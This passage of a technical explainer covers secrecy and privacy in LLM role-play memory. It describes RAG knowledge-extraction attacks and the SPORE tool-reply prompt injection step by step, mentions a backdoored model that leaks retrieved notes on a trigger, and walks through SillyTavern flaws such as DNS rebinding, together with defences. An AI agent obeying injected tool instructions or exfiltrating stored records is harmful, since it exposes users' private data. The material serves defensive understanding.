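Zhang compared several ways to filter the scene before the character replies. The simplest for a user to add is a prompt that has the model list what the character can perceive and understand, then answer from that list. In the first experiment, this lowered net use by 64.7%. Permitted use, the share of replies that use a fact the character is allowed to know, fell by only 2 points.

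The method fails when the hidden fact gets into the list. GLM-4.7-Flash included it in 91% of its lists for foreign speech, and Qwen3.5-9B in 53%. Six models listed unheard speech as heard in 39–93% of cases. Four others, including Gemma-4-31B, kept hidden facts out of their lists and then leaked almost nothing.

In the second experiment, Zhang compared the full scene with four other treatments on six open-weight models. The first number in each cell is the net use of forbidden facts, in points, and the second is the permitted use, in per cent, when the character had access.

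| What the model receives | Unheard speech | Unknown language | Hidden action | Private message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full scene | 57 / 90 | 31 / 92 | 46 / 79 | 57 / 94 |
| The full scene, with an access flag and a written rule | 34 / 93 | 32 / 96 | 27 / 97 | 31 / 97 |
| A view that the model filters for itself | 48 / 94 | 2 / 63 | 22 / 82 | 5 / 53 |
| The scene without the forbidden event | 0 / 89 | 0 / 88 | 0 / 81 | 0 / 91 |
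| A character view built by the program | 0 / 89 | 0 / 88 | 0 / 81 | 0 / 91 |

The written rule did not reduce permitted use, but it left roughly 30 points of leakage for every kind of event. Having the model filter the scene for itself nearly stopped leaks of foreign speech and private messages but hardly reduced leaks of unheard speech. It also prevented many legitimate answers. A character who had received a message used its contents only 53% of the time. Qwen3.8-27B reduced a Japanese sentence to "Casey says something in Japanese" even for a character who spoke Japanese, and its permitted use for that kind of scene fell from 86% to 0%.

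Deleting the event stops the leak because the model can't repeat text it never received, but it also removes what the character could legitimately notice. If Alex hides a glove while Mira watches from across the room, Mira should know that Alex put something away, even if she can't tell what or where.

The character view replaces the forbidden event with its observable part, such as "Alex appears to put something away." In tests on four models, characters with this view reported the observable part in every reply, compared with 32% of replies when the program deleted the whole event. Across all 11 models, the view reduced average net use from 60.7 points to zero and left permitted use almost unchanged.

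Zhang's scenes were short, each had one hidden fact, and the program always had correct information about who could perceive it. Such information is rarely available in a long group chat.

### Building a character's view

To build such a view, the program has to record who perceived each event. At Mira's turn, it first selects the events she perceived, then searches those for relevant ones.

| Event | Who knows the full fact | What Mira's view contains |
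|---|---|---|
| Mira hides contraband in the cellar | Mira | The full note |
| Bob tells the harbour master that he will report her | Bob and the harbour master | Nothing |
| Two sailors agree in Spanish, at her bar, to meet at the church | The sailors | A note that two sailors spoke Spanish |
| The harbour tax rises | Everyone in town | The full note |

The keyword or vector search then runs only on the last column, so it cannot return Bob's plan, however closely Alice's question matches it. This does not replace separation between users, because Alice may not be entitled to everything Mira knows.

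The record of who was present should stay in the code. Zhang also tested putting a list of each event's witnesses in the prompt. For three of the four kinds of event, the models leaked 18–33 points more with this list than with a direct flag on the event.

The rest of the prompt needs the same filtering. Bob's talk with the harbour master may still be in the recent chat history, which a filter on the vector store doesn't cover. A scenario written for the player can also reveal the plot to the character. For fixed lore, SillyTavern users can do part of this filtering by hand with the character filter on lorebook entries.

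Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, describe a complete version of this design for the party game Werewolf. Nine language-model players take secret roles, and three of them are werewolves who try to eliminate the others without being identified. Only the game engine holds the full list of roles. Before player i acts at time t, a separate part of the program builds that player's context:

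x_i^t = f(H_public^t, H_i,private^t, S_visible^t, A_i^t)

The two H terms are the public history and the private history, which contains the events that only player i may see. S covers public facts such as who is still alive, and A lists the actions that player i may take. A werewolf's private history includes the names of the other werewolves, and the seer's includes the results of each nightly check.

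The program converts this context to plain JSON text before sending it to the model. If it passed a live game object instead, the code that runs the player might follow a link from that object to the hidden roles. Gao and colleagues call this a code-level boundary, as opposed to an instruction in the prompt. A villager in this game cannot leak the werewolves' names, however a question is worded, although the villager may guess them. The experiments examined how players use their beliefs about each other and did not compare leaks with and without the boundary.

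### Perspective tags in a long story

A game engine already has a record of who was in which room. In a novel or a free-form chat, something has to work that out from the prose. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Staying In Character*, built a system called ReverieMem that does this for characters from books. It stores each fact as

f = (s, p, o, κ, V)

where s, p and o are a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Drebber, went to, Euston Station". κ is the cause, if the story gives one, and V is the set of characters who may know the fact. For character c, the search covers only

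F_c = {f ∈ F : c ∈ V(f)}

A character can know a fact in four ways. The first two are taking part in an event and observing it. In *A Study in Scarlet*, Stangerson knows about the trip to Euston because he travelled with Drebber, and Jefferson Hope knows because he followed and watched them. The third is belonging to an organisation where the fact is public, so members of the Reform Club in *Around the World in Eighty Days* can know about a photograph that hangs in the club. The fourth is common knowledge, such as the length of summer evenings.

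ReverieMem also keeps first-person summaries of the scenes each character attended. When neither the summaries nor the permitted facts support an answer, its prompt instructs the character to admit that it does not know.

Tang and colleagues tested it with 4,386 multiple-choice questions about eight novels. Some questions concerned facts that the character could know at that point in the story. For the others, the right answer was that the character could not say. All the versions below used GPT-5-mini.

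| Version | Correct when the character could know | Correct refusal when the character could not |
|---|---|---|
| Character description only, no retrieval | 36.4% | 38.2% |
| Ordinary RAG over the whole book | 63.8% | 10.0% |
| ReverieMem | 68.1% | 81.2% |
| ReverieMem without the limit on who knows what | 55.0% | 49.8% |
| ReverieMem with randomised tags | 30.5% | 77.2% |

Characters were much worse at admitting ignorance with ordinary RAG than with no retrieval, because RAG gave them the answers. The tags account for a large part of ReverieMem's advantage, but even without them ReverieMem refused correctly about five times as often as ordinary RAG, presumably helped by the scene summaries and the instruction to admit gaps.

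Randomising the tags harmed characters' recall more than their secrecy. Characters still refused most of the questions they should have refused, but they answered fewer than a third of those they should have been able to answer. Careless tagging might therefore first make a character seem forgetful. Tags that are consistently too generous would instead lead characters to reveal facts they should not know.

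The 81.2% mostly measures how well the system follows good tags. It is much weaker evidence that the system could produce good tags from an unedited chat. The tags that limit the search follow the same rules that decide which questions a character should refuse, and Tang and colleagues checked both themselves. They also discarded questions where the right answer was unclear.

Even with those tags, characters answered nearly a fifth of the questions they should have refused. The model might have guessed, or drawn on its training data, which may well include *Dracula* and *Treasure Island*. Filtering a store cannot remove what the model learned in training. This is less of a concern for Mira's creator, because no published book describes Mira's cellar.

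ReverieMem took 6.4 seconds per reply, compared with 3.0 seconds for a character with only a description. A simpler single-pass version took 5.8 seconds, so most of the difference comes from using memory at all. These times exclude the time needed to build the memory.

Other systems divide memory by character too. Zhang describes MENTOR, which gives every role its own memory to stop facts passing between roles. That makes accidental sharing harder, though a program would have to copy a public event into every memory that should contain it. OpenVault, the memory add-on for SillyTavern, is closer to ReverieMem. It attaches a list of witnesses to each event it extracts from the chat and lets characters recall only what they experienced, overheard or were told directly. Its developers give no measurements of how well this works.

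The tags have to change with the story. If Alice warns Mira about Bob's plan, the program must add Mira to the people who know it, with Alice as her source, or she will forget the warning by the next scene.

Summaries need tags as well. A note that combines Bob's plan with the rise in the harbour tax contains a secret, even though everyone knows about the tax. The safe rule is to show a combined note only to characters who know everything in it:

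V(summary) = V(f₁) ∩ V(f₂) ∩ …

Under this rule, Mira would not see the combined note but could still retrieve the separate one about the tax. Every 50 messages, OpenVault uses its record of relationships to summarize the state of the world. If that summary reaches every character without a similar restriction, it could reveal facts that the witness lists are meant to keep from them.

### Secrets a character needs in order to act

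None of this stops Mira from revealing her smuggling. She took part in it, so correct tags make it visible to her. Werewolves similarly must know their teammates to avoid choosing them as victims, but must hide those names during the public discussion. The code-level boundary keeps the names from the villagers' models, but a werewolf's model receives them and could reveal them.

Gao and colleagues add a check that removes or rejects text that leaks a role from the model's reply before it enters the game. A similar check for Mira could search her lines for "smuggling", "contraband" and the names of her partners. It would catch an open confession but could miss a hint, and it would have to allow for innocent uses of these words, such as Mira complaining about smugglers to appear respectable.

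Another approach is to tell the model how the character behaves but not why. Mira's prompt could include an instruction never to let guests into the cellar and to change the subject if they ask. She can then reveal that the cellar is off limits, which guests would discover anyway, but not what is in it. This makes her a shallower character, because she can't invent a lie that fits the facts and may make up a reason that contradicts the plot.

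A game could also choose a character's actions and write her dialogue in separate steps. Ordinary code, or a model call that players never see, would use the full secret to decide that Mira moves the crates before the customs officer arrives. The model that writes her dialogue would receive only the instruction to greet the officer and seem unhurried. This protects the secret during ordinary conversation, but it fails when Mira has to act on the secret by talking, such as when she negotiates a price with a fellow smuggler, because the dialogue model's prompt then has to include what she is selling.

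For such scenes, the author can at least limit how many secrets the prompt contains. Mira may need to know that she smuggles brandy and that the officer must not find it, but she probably does not need the date of the next landing, the names of the whole crew or the ending of the story. If a patient player eventually gets her to confess, she then reveals the smuggling but not the rest of the plot.

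## Extracting stored notes by questioning the character

A patient player can try to extract the whole store rather than a single note. Each new question to Mira can bring different notes into the prompt, and each reply may reveal part of them. Researchers have automated this attack with programs that write the questions and collect the answers.

The attack matters mainly on hosted services, because someone who runs the front end can display the prompt directly. The experiments below questioned assistants and agents, not role-play characters, although a few of the stores held Harry Potter or Pokémon text, which is close to lore.

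### Steering the search and commanding the model

Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, write the attacker's query in round t as two parts joined together:

Q_t = I_t + C

The information part, I_t, steers the search towards one region of the store. The command, C, is an instruction to the model to reproduce whatever the search returned. C usually stays the same, while I_t changes every round to reach notes the attacker has not seen.

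The attacker uses earlier answers to choose the next I_t. RAG-Thief has a language model continue the passages it has already stolen, because the continuation may resemble a neighbouring note. DGEA finds a point in the embedding space far from all the stolen text and assembles words whose embedding is close to that point. PirateRAG, the attack introduced in *Pirates of the RAG* (2024), uses an open-source model to write queries that maximise the attack's estimated coverage of the store.

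An attack fails if either part fails. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LeakDojo*, ran six attacks with 200 queries each and found that the amount leaked is roughly a product:

leakage ≈ (share of possible notes retrieved) × (share of queries that make the model leak)

The "possible notes" are the most notes the queries could have returned if none came back twice. With GPT-5.1 answering from a store of company emails, PirateRAG retrieved 85.7% of that maximum, and 99.0% of its queries triggered a leak. Multiplying the two rates gives 84.8%, close to the measured leakage of 83.2%. RAG-Thief retrieved 57.6%, but only 4.0% of its queries got GPT-5.1 to copy anything, so its leakage was 3.3%.

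The choice of model can matter more than the choice of attack. The PirateRAG attack extracted 88.3% of the maximum from a set of emails with Gemini-3-flash, but only 6.8% from the same emails with DeepSeek-V3. Across 14 models, Zhang and colleagues found that models that followed instructions better tended to leak more. This is a drawback for role-play, where people look for models that follow a character card's directions closely.

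### Attacks that use only ordinary questions

*Silent Leaks* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes IKEA, an attack that rebuilds the stored knowledge from replies to questions a curious user might ask. It does not use a command to recite the notes, which would be easy to recognise.

IKEA needs to know the store's general subject, which a character's public description would supply. It first generates a varied set of keywords on that subject and writes a natural question around one of them. If the system refuses to answer, or the reply has little to do with the question, IKEA becomes less likely to choose similar keywords again. After a useful reply, it picks a new keyword w that minimises

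s(w, q), subject to s(w, y) ≥ γ · s(q, y)

Here q is the last question, y is the reply, s is cosine similarity and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The condition keeps the new keyword close to the reply, and so to subjects the store covers. Within that limit, IKEA picks the keyword least similar to the last question. If Alice asks about storms and Mira mentions a customs officer, the next question might be about bribes. IKEA drops a line of questioning once the replies start to repeat.

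Wang and colleagues report that the IKEA attack extracted over 91% of the text chunks with a 96% success rate and evaded filters on both questions and replies.

The attacker still has to work out which parts of a reply came from the store. *Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems by Exploiting Knowledge Asymmetry* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier attacks often failed to do this when a reply mixed stored text with the model's own knowledge. The problem should be worse with Mira, who makes things up all the time. Alice could ask again in a new chat, since a stored detail is more likely to recur than an improvised one, but that takes more questions.

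### Coverage and verbatim recovery

Coverage is the share of the store that the attacker's queries reach. Verbatim recovery is the share that the attacker ends up holding in nearly the original words. The two can be far apart, even in Mira's store of four notes. Suppose Alice asks several questions with these results:

| Note | Did the search return it? | What Mira said | Covered? | Recovered verbatim? |
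|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sealed door in the cellar | Yes | Almost the note's own words | Yes | Yes |
| Mira's smuggling | Yes | A hint in different words | Yes | No |
| Bob's real name and city | Yes, alongside the cellar door | Nothing | Yes | No |
| The harbour tax | No | Nothing | No | No |

Coverage is 75% and verbatim recovery is 25%, but Alice learned something from two of the four notes, so neither figure measures what she knows. Coverage counts Bob's note, which Mira didn't reveal, and verbatim recovery leaves out the smuggling, which Alice learned about but not word for word.

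Verbatim recovery usually depends on a score called ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. One common version is

F1 = 2L / (m + n)

where L is the length of that series and m and n are the lengths of the two texts. Suppose the note reads "Mira smuggles brandy through the cellar at every new moon", and she tells Alice, "When the moon is dark, casks of spirits come in under the inn." The texts have 10 and 13 words and share only "the … moon", so the score is 4/23, or 0.17. Researchers often require a score above 0.5. Mira has given away the smuggling, yet the measure records no leak.

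Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues (2026), in *SNAPRAG*, measured coverage and verbatim recovery on five stores. On one store, RAGCrawler, an attack that gathers information from natural answers, covered 84.1% of the content but recovered 0.5% verbatim. Their own attack, which demands exact copies, covered 97.3% of the same store and recovered 96.9% verbatim.

The difference between the measures also partly explains the conflicting results for IKEA. Zhang and colleagues counted only text close to the original and found that IKEA leaked 7–30% of the possible maximum with Gemini-3-flash and GPT-5.1, far below its original result. But its questions also reached only 15–68% of the distinct notes they could have reached, because they kept retrieving the same ones. IKEA's original figure is probably too high to expect on an unfamiliar system.

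### The February 2026 benchmark

Qi and colleagues tested six attacks and four defences under the same conditions, with three embedding models and four language models. They built stores from medical dialogues, company emails, Harry Potter and a Pokémon encyclopedia. The language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, are now old, but the search results depend much less on them.

For the search, they measured

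(distinct target notes retrieved) / (all notes retrieved, counting repeats)

If an attack's queries return 600 notes and only 150 are distinct, it scores 25%. The score is the share of returned notes that are distinct, so it doesn't measure how much of the store the attack has reached. One of the defences was a similarity threshold.

| Attack | How it steers the search | Score with no defence | Score with a threshold |
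|---|---|---|---|
| Random text | A model writes random sentences | 11.7% | 6.0% |
| Random tokens | It strings random tokens together | 20.3% | 11.2% |
| IKEA | Ordinary questions on the store's subject | 24.5% | 31.3% |
| CopyBreak | It alternates new subjects with continuations of stolen text | 26.5% | 22.4% |
| Random embeddings | It builds text to match randomly chosen embeddings | 56.9% | 28.7% |
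| DGEA | It moves away from everything already stolen | 60.9% | 24.0% |

DGEA explores best without a defence, but its queries are not in natural language and match the stored notes poorly, so the threshold removes much of what they retrieve. It also works well only if the attacker has the target's embedding model. IKEA's score rises with the threshold, presumably because the threshold removes more repeated notes than new ones. When the researchers also made each query differ from all previous queries, every attack improved, and IKEA's score without a defence rose from 24.5% to 35.5%.

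The model generally complied with a plain request to repeat the text but often refused when ordered to ignore previous instructions. It complied most often with detailed, multi-step commands.

The format of the stored knowledge also affected how much attackers could extract. Qi and colleagues compared whole records, such as one email or one medical exchange, with fixed-length pieces and with triplets, which reduce a text to two things and the relation between them. Attackers extracted the least from fixed-length pieces, because the cuts break up the content and overlapping pieces return the same words twice. Triplets leaked the most private information per token.

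A lorebook entry has to make sense on its own, so it resembles a whole record. A memory program that turns conversations into short facts, such as "Bob, lives in, Lisbon", stores them in a format closer to the one that leaks most. Splitting Mira's notes at arbitrary points would slow an attacker slightly, but it would also leave Mira with incomplete sentences to work from.

### How far ALDEN and SNAPRAG reach, and what they cost

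*ALDEN* (Lyu, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces an attack of the same name that adapts its questions to what the store seems to contain. After each reply, the attack groups the keywords by meaning and estimates how much of the store each subject takes up. It then favours subjects it has asked about less, chooses several that are far apart, and has a language model write the next question with a command attached.

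With 250 queries and three notes returned for each, ALDEN obtained 574–711 distinct notes when it was looking for personal details, depending on the store and the model, while PirateRAG obtained 385–609. The difference in leaked personal details was much larger. On the medical store with Llama 2 7B, 62.0% of ALDEN's queries leaked at least one, compared with 8.8% of PirateRAG's. Giving ALDEN the store's true mix of subjects improved its results only slightly, so an outsider who has to guess the mix can do almost as well.

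Lyu and colleagues report totals of up to 1,714 leaked chunks, including repeats, but 250 queries at three notes per query can return at most 750 notes. They may have counted one note as several pieces. Their counts of distinct notes stay below 750 but could be inflated in the same way.

Having GPT-4o mini write the 250 questions cost about $0.022. That leaves out whatever the target service charges for answering them.

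SNAPRAG writes its queries without a language model. It replaces tokens in a stolen passage until the embedding has moved away from those of the passage and the other queries built on it. Coşğun and colleagues tested it on five stores of 1,000 notes each, paired with models of 3–8 billion parameters. It recovered 68.5–79.3% of each of three stores within 2,000 queries, and 92.1% and 96.9% of the other two within 1,000. Each search returned ten notes from the two stores that lost the most, and three or five from the others.

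Extracting half of a store took between 208 and 997 queries. The same number of tokens would cost $6.69–12.07 at the prices of GPT-6 Sol, a current commercial model, and $0.17–0.32 at the prices of a small Llama model. These estimates price a recorded amount of text and don't show that GPT-6 Sol would reveal the notes. Multiplying the number of queries by the average time to prepare each one gives 22–27 hours per store on two graphics cards. This is not much of an obstacle for an attacker who can leave a computer running for a day or so.

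### Attacking memories already separated by user

Many services give each user a separate memory, so Alice can't retrieve Bob's notes however she words her questions. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Isolated but Exposed*, found an attack that works even when this separation is intact. The attacker controls a tool that Bob's agent calls, such as a weather service, rather than questioning the agent as a user.

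The SPORE attack works only if the user's agent has access to the attacker's tool and the user asks for something that makes the agent call it. The agent must also automatically search its memory using each tool reply as the query, and be able to include what it finds in its next call to the tool. The attacker does not need to see the model, the system prompt or the memory. A developer could publish an honest tool and change what its server returns months later, without anyone updating the agent.

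SPORE then works as follows:

1. **Command.** The tool's first reply tells the agent to keep calling the tool and to include the whole conversation each time. This instruction stays in the agent's recent history.
2. **Extraction.** Each later reply contains only text that steers the memory search, such as a phrase about illness. The agent retrieves Bob's matching records and sends them to the tool in its next call. The attacker uses them to choose the next phrase.
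3. **Reactivation.** Agent programs commonly allow 5–20 tool calls per request. Before the limit, the tool sends an instruction to answer Bob normally and resume the attack later. That instruction can remain in the current session or enter long-term memory.

The attack is effective because the attacker sends the command separately. If every reply repeated the command, its wording would pull all the searches towards the same region of the memory, and the agent would keep finding the same records.

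The main tests used a memory of 200 medical records and an agent running GPT-5-mini, with three records returned per search.

| How the attack continues | Times the user triggers the tool | Records extracted |
|---|---|---|
| It restarts only when the user triggers the tool | 200 | 80.0% |
| It stays in the session's recent history | 1 | 14.0% |
| It stays in the session's recent history | 5 | 25.0% |
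| It stays in the session's recent history | 20 | 47.0% |
| It saves itself in long-term memory | 1, followed by 200 ordinary questions | 76.5% |

RAG-Thief, adapted to the same setting, extracted 30.0% with 200 triggers. The ordinary questions in the last row were about a subject chosen to retrieve the saved instruction, such as the user's plans for last week. With questions on less related subjects, SPORE still extracted 42.0%.

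Gao and colleagues also set up their own agents with test data on two commercial platforms, Dify and Coze, where SPORE's extraction rate was 29.5–67.5%. If the user signs in to the tool, the attacker can read the user's identity from the sign-in token and link the stolen records to it. Bob might notice something wrong, though, because in the first row's test the agent properly answered only 61.5% of his requests and returned an error for the rest.

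Filtering the tool's replies for injected instructions lowered extraction from 80.0% to 54.0%. A rule in the system prompt against sending out private data lowered it to 32.5%. The researchers recommend enforcing limits outside the model on which memories each tool may receive, but they did not test this.

SPORE does not work against a character with no tools. It was built for systems such as a companion that stores information about a user's health and can also check the weather or search the web.

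### Unpublished lore and users' disclosures

If an author keeps unpublished lore in Mira's store, players might learn the ending early, or a competitor might copy the whole world. Neither requires the author's exact words. Wang and colleagues built a substitute question-answering system from the knowledge IKEA had collected, and it performed close to the original. A copied Mira might lack the author's style but would contain most of the same information. A few leaked entries are enough to spoil a surprise, but the author's main protection against copying is the size of the store, because a competitor would need most of it to rebuild the world.

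A single leaked note may be enough to harm Bob. If Mira tells Alice his real name and city, the privacy of the rest of the store does not help him. Average coverage is therefore a poor measure of his risk, and ALDEN's counts of personal details are more relevant because it searched for them deliberately. A leak can also happen without an attack. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) gives the example of a medical assistant that answers a question about the side effects of radiation therapy and adds details that identify a patient.

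Some notes are also easier to guess at than others. Alice can ask about smuggling because inns in stories often have smugglers, but she may not know that Bob exists. An attack that explores the store by subject could still find the note about him, as the question about the inn did in the earlier example.

### Instructions to refuse

In *SoK*, Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) reviewed 72 papers on privacy in retrieval systems and found that few of those discussing leakage state exactly which form they protect against. The form matters here because an instruction, a filter on replies and a change to the store each stop different attacks.

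The simplest defence is to tell the model not to reveal stored text. In tests by Qi and colleagues, this reduced copying by every attack that used an explicit command, but it did little against IKEA. A separate model that checked each question for bad intent blocked most queries that contained a command, but it also let IKEA's through, because the questions themselves were harmless. An instruction not to reveal stored text also has to specify which of Mira's notes it covers, because she is supposed to tell guests about the harbour tax.

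Telling the model to summarise the notes instead of repeating them works well against copying. On a store of Vietnamese medical questions, it reduced the copied share from 100% to 4% for random tokens and from 99% to 13% for DGEA. However, Lyu and colleagues found that summarising the notes before the model received them did not substantially reduce how much ALDEN extracted. A summary of Bob's note may still contain his name. Mira still revealed the smuggling, even though she already puts her notes into her own words and so has some of this protection without any extra instruction.

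General safety filters are a poor substitute. Coşğun and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 to check prompts and replies in their five systems. SNAPRAG's recovery fell from 68.5% to 50.7% on a store of Wikipedia passages, but only from 96.9% to 96.3% on a store of scientific papers. On the Wikipedia store, half of the filter's flags were for hateful content, which suggests that it was responding more to the subject of the notes than to their extraction. A lorebook about a cruel empire might trigger it constantly, even without an attack.

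### Matching replies against stored text

Output matching compares each reply with the stored notes and blocks it if they overlap too much. Wang and colleagues used a ROUGE-L limit of 0.5, which IKEA evaded by never asking for copies. Mira's remark about the dark moon scored 0.17 and would pass easily. *RAGLeak* (2026) points out that paraphrasing can lose or alter details, so an attacker who evades the filter this way may get less accurate notes. Its own attack avoids both the filter and this loss by using a model that someone has tampered with beforehand. The model behaves normally until it sees a trigger, then outputs the retrieved notes in encoded form. The attack only works through a tampered model, but people who download role-play models from strangers probably have reason to take it seriously.

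Matching works better for names than for plot secrets, which can be revealed without using any fixed string. Bob's surname is likely to stay the same in any rewording, so a search for that exact string would catch most careless leaks, though not a name spelled out letter by letter. The filter should compare replies only with notes that the current player isn't allowed to hear, or it will block Mira for quoting the harbour tax correctly.

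A newer defence, CanaryRAG, detects extraction while the system runs. In *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026), it cut the recovery of stored text to near zero in most tests against PirateRAG and RAG-Thief, even though the attackers knew the system's subject. Both attacks try to make the system copy out its stored text, so the result may not hold for IKEA.

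### Limiting questions and retrieved notes

A query limit protects a large store better than a small one. SNAPRAG needed 997 queries to recover half of a 1,000-note store that returned three notes at a time, about six times the theoretical minimum of 167. If the same ratio held for a character with forty notes, recovering half the store would take, as a rough guess, 42 messages. An evening of role-play could easily run longer, so a limit low enough to stop the attack would annoy honest players. An attacker can also open several accounts. Limits still make bulk theft from a large pooled store slower and easier to notice.

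Returning fewer notes per query has a similar effect. SPORE extracted about 60% of the records when each search returned two and 90.5% when it returned six. ALDEN also obtained more as the number rose from one to nine. But an attacker can make up for the lower number by asking more questions, while Mira has to answer without the notes that were left out.

A stricter similarity threshold first stops queries that match the stored notes poorly. Qi and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.3 made DGEA and the random attacks clearly less effective, but had much less effect on IKEA and CopyBreak, whose queries typically scored around 0.4. At 0.5 and above, nearly every attack retrieved almost nothing, but honest questions also lost many of the notes they needed. Thresholds from different embedding models are not directly comparable, so an owner would have to test them on the character's own notes.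 No threshold protects a note that closely matches an honest question, and in the inn example, Bob's scored 0.96.

### Leaving secrets out of the store

A note that is not in the store cannot leak from it. An author can keep the ending in a private file and add each chapter's lore only when the players reach it. If groups play at different speeds, each needs its own copy of the store. Otherwise, a slower group could question Mira about chapters that only a faster group has reached.

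The program can filter users' disclosures before saving them. Mira may need to remember that Bob is afraid of storms and dislikes his job. She almost certainly doesn't need his surname or his employer's name, and a short list of details never to save would exclude much of what ALDEN targeted. If she does need a personal fact, a permission filter can keep it out of other players' searches. The program has to apply the same rules to its summaries and saved chats, because deleting Bob's note doesn't remove his name from last week's summary.

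## Reading stolen files and embeddings

Someone who copies Mira's files can read Bob's name without asking her anything. They can get the files through a flaw in the front end or from a server that its owner left open to the internet. Even a file that contains only embeddings can expose notes, because an attacker can sometimes work out the original text from a vector, which researchers call embedding inversion.

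### How a website could read local chats

In SillyTavern versions before 1.13.4, a malicious website could use the owner's browser to reach a copy running on the owner's computer. An attacker could then read chats, install malicious extensions or insert fake pages to steal passwords. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59159* (2025), an entry in the flaw catalogue of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the severity 9.6 out of 10.

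The technique is DNS rebinding, which changes the address behind a domain name while a page is open. Miggo's *CVE-2025-59159* outlines how it works:

1. Alice visits the attacker's website while SillyTavern is running. Her browser looks up the domain, gets the address of the attacker's server and loads a page with a script in it.
2. The lookup expires after a short time. The attacker now points the same domain at 127.0.0.1, the address that every computer uses for itself.
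3. The script sends another request to the domain. The request goes to Alice's own SillyTavern, and because the domain name hasn't changed, the browser lets the script read the answer.

By default, SillyTavern accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. That doesn't stop this attack, since the request comes from Alice's own browser.

Version 1.13.4 added a check that compares the domain name in each request with a list of allowed names. With the check on, the server would reject the script's request because it still contains the attacker's domain. The developers left the check off so that existing setups would keep working, and SillyTavern's *Configuration File* still lists it as off. By default, the server logs requests with unknown domains but doesn't block them. Alice therefore has to update SillyTavern and switch the check on.

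### Flaws open to logged-in users

*CVE-2026-34524* (2026), an entry in the OSV database of open-source software flaws, describes a path traversal, in which a request for one file contains a path that leads to another. In SillyTavern versions before 1.17.0, a logged-in attacker could use the functions for exporting and deleting chats to read or delete any file in their own data folder, including the vector files stored there.

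Bob could have used this flaw to open only his own folder, not Alice's. But each folder also contains a file of secrets, such as keys for paid services, which SillyTavern normally masks on screen. Someone who briefly used Alice's session could have copied both her keys and her notes.

Limiting an attack to logged-in users also offers little protection if the server requires no password. OSV's *CVE-2026-44650* (2026) reports that the default configuration required no authentication. The entry covers a different flaw, which let an attacker delete a user's whole extensions folder. Version 1.18.0 fixed that flaw.

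Two more flaws matter mainly on shared servers. OSV's *CVE-2026-26286* (2026) reports that, before version 1.16.0, a logged-in user could make the server fetch any address and return the full response. Bob could have used this to read a vector database that the operator kept on the private network without a password. The fix restricts such downloads to a list of approved domains.

The other flaw could have let Bob log in as Alice. Some owners use single sign-on, in which a separate program checks the password and passes the username to SillyTavern in a request header. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-44649*, versions before 1.18.0 did not check that the header came from that program. Anyone who could reach the server directly could therefore log in as any user, including an administrator, by putting that person's username in the header. The option is off by default, so the flaw affected only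 owners who had turned it on.

### Which protections are off by default

SillyTavern's defaults suit one person at one computer. They become risky when the owner opens the server to a phone or to friends.

| Protection | Default | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing connections from other devices | On | The owner has to change this to chat from a phone |
| List of allowed network addresses | On, with only the same computer listed | It keeps out other devices until the owner adds them |
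| Password for the whole server | Off | If switched on, the preset login is "user" and "password" |
| Separate user accounts | Off | All data goes into one account |
| Check on domain names | Off | DNS rebinding remains possible |
| HTTPS | Off | Chats cross the network unencrypted |

The server backs up chats automatically and keeps 50 copies by default. If Bob deletes a message that contains his surname, an older backup may still include the message.

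According to SillyTavern's *Multi-user mode*, the server stores every user's chats and keys in plain text, and account passwords "are not a security feature". The developers advise against using the program with untrusted users or on a public server, so a service with strangers like Alice and Bob needs software designed for that purpose. For outside access, SillyTavern's *Administration* recommends a VPN or a tunnelling service, along with a firewall, a server password and HTTPS.

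### Servers left open to the internet

The best-documented exposure of role-play text came from model servers. In March 2025, the security company UpGuard (2025) found about 400 publicly reachable servers running llama.cpp, a free program for running language models. On 117 of them, anyone could read the prompts through a debugging feature that llama.cpp's documentation warns against.

Most of those 117 exposed nothing private, since 50 showed a standard test question and 44 had no prompt. But three were running long erotic role-plays. UpGuard checked two of them once a minute for 24 hours and collected 952 different messages from 108 scenarios. A leaked prompt can reveal lore and private memories even if the vector store is secure.

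In a separate survey in April 2025, UpGuard (2025) found 1,170 publicly reachable databases running Chroma, a popular vector store, and 406 of them returned data to anonymous visitors. Most contained only experiments, but one held personal details of people who make designs for Canva. Chroma did not require a login unless the owner enabled one. Anonymous visitors could also change an open database, and UpGuard showed how to add misleading documents and delete correct ones. With that access, Bob could replace the note about the sealed door without talking to Mira.

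Orca Security found open vector databases containing medical records, home addresses and passwords. One stored customer support tickets, and the researchers used passwords from them to log in to customers' accounts on other platforms. Orca sells a product that finds such databases, and it doesn't report how many it found, so its findings show how bad an exposure can be but not how common exposures are. LeakIX's *What We Found Scanning the Internet in 2026* (2026) mentions uranium-mining documents that anyone could search.

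Not every open AI server exposes stored text. Intruder sent "Hello" to more than 5,000 servers running Ollama, another program for local models, and 31% answered without a login. Strangers could therefore use those models, but the test didn't show that they could read anyone's notes.

### Plain text beside the vector

In most of these cases, the thief doesn't need embedding inversion, because a vector store commonly keeps the original text beside each vector so that a search can return it for the prompt. Orca describes this for vector databases in general, and UpGuard found that Chroma's "documents" are typically simple strings. SillyTavern's files work the same way, as described in the opening section.

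Inversion matters when someone gets the vectors without the text. A service might keep its notes on its own server and store the vectors in a rented database. It might encrypt the text but leave the vectors readable so that it can search them, or delete a note but leave its vector in the database. Operators who assume that vectors are meaningless numbers may also protect them less carefully.

### Guess, embed, compare and correct

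The attacker needs the stolen vector and a way to run the embedding model that produced it. They can then test any guess by computing its embedding and checking how close it comes to the stolen one. Morris and colleagues turned this into an automatic method called vec2text in 2023. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, describe its steps:

1. **Guess.** A language model trained on pairs of texts and vectors writes a first draft from the stolen vector.
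2. **Embed.** The program computes the draft's embedding.
3. **Compare.** It measures the cosine similarity between this embedding and the stolen vector.
4. **Correct.** A second trained model writes a better draft.
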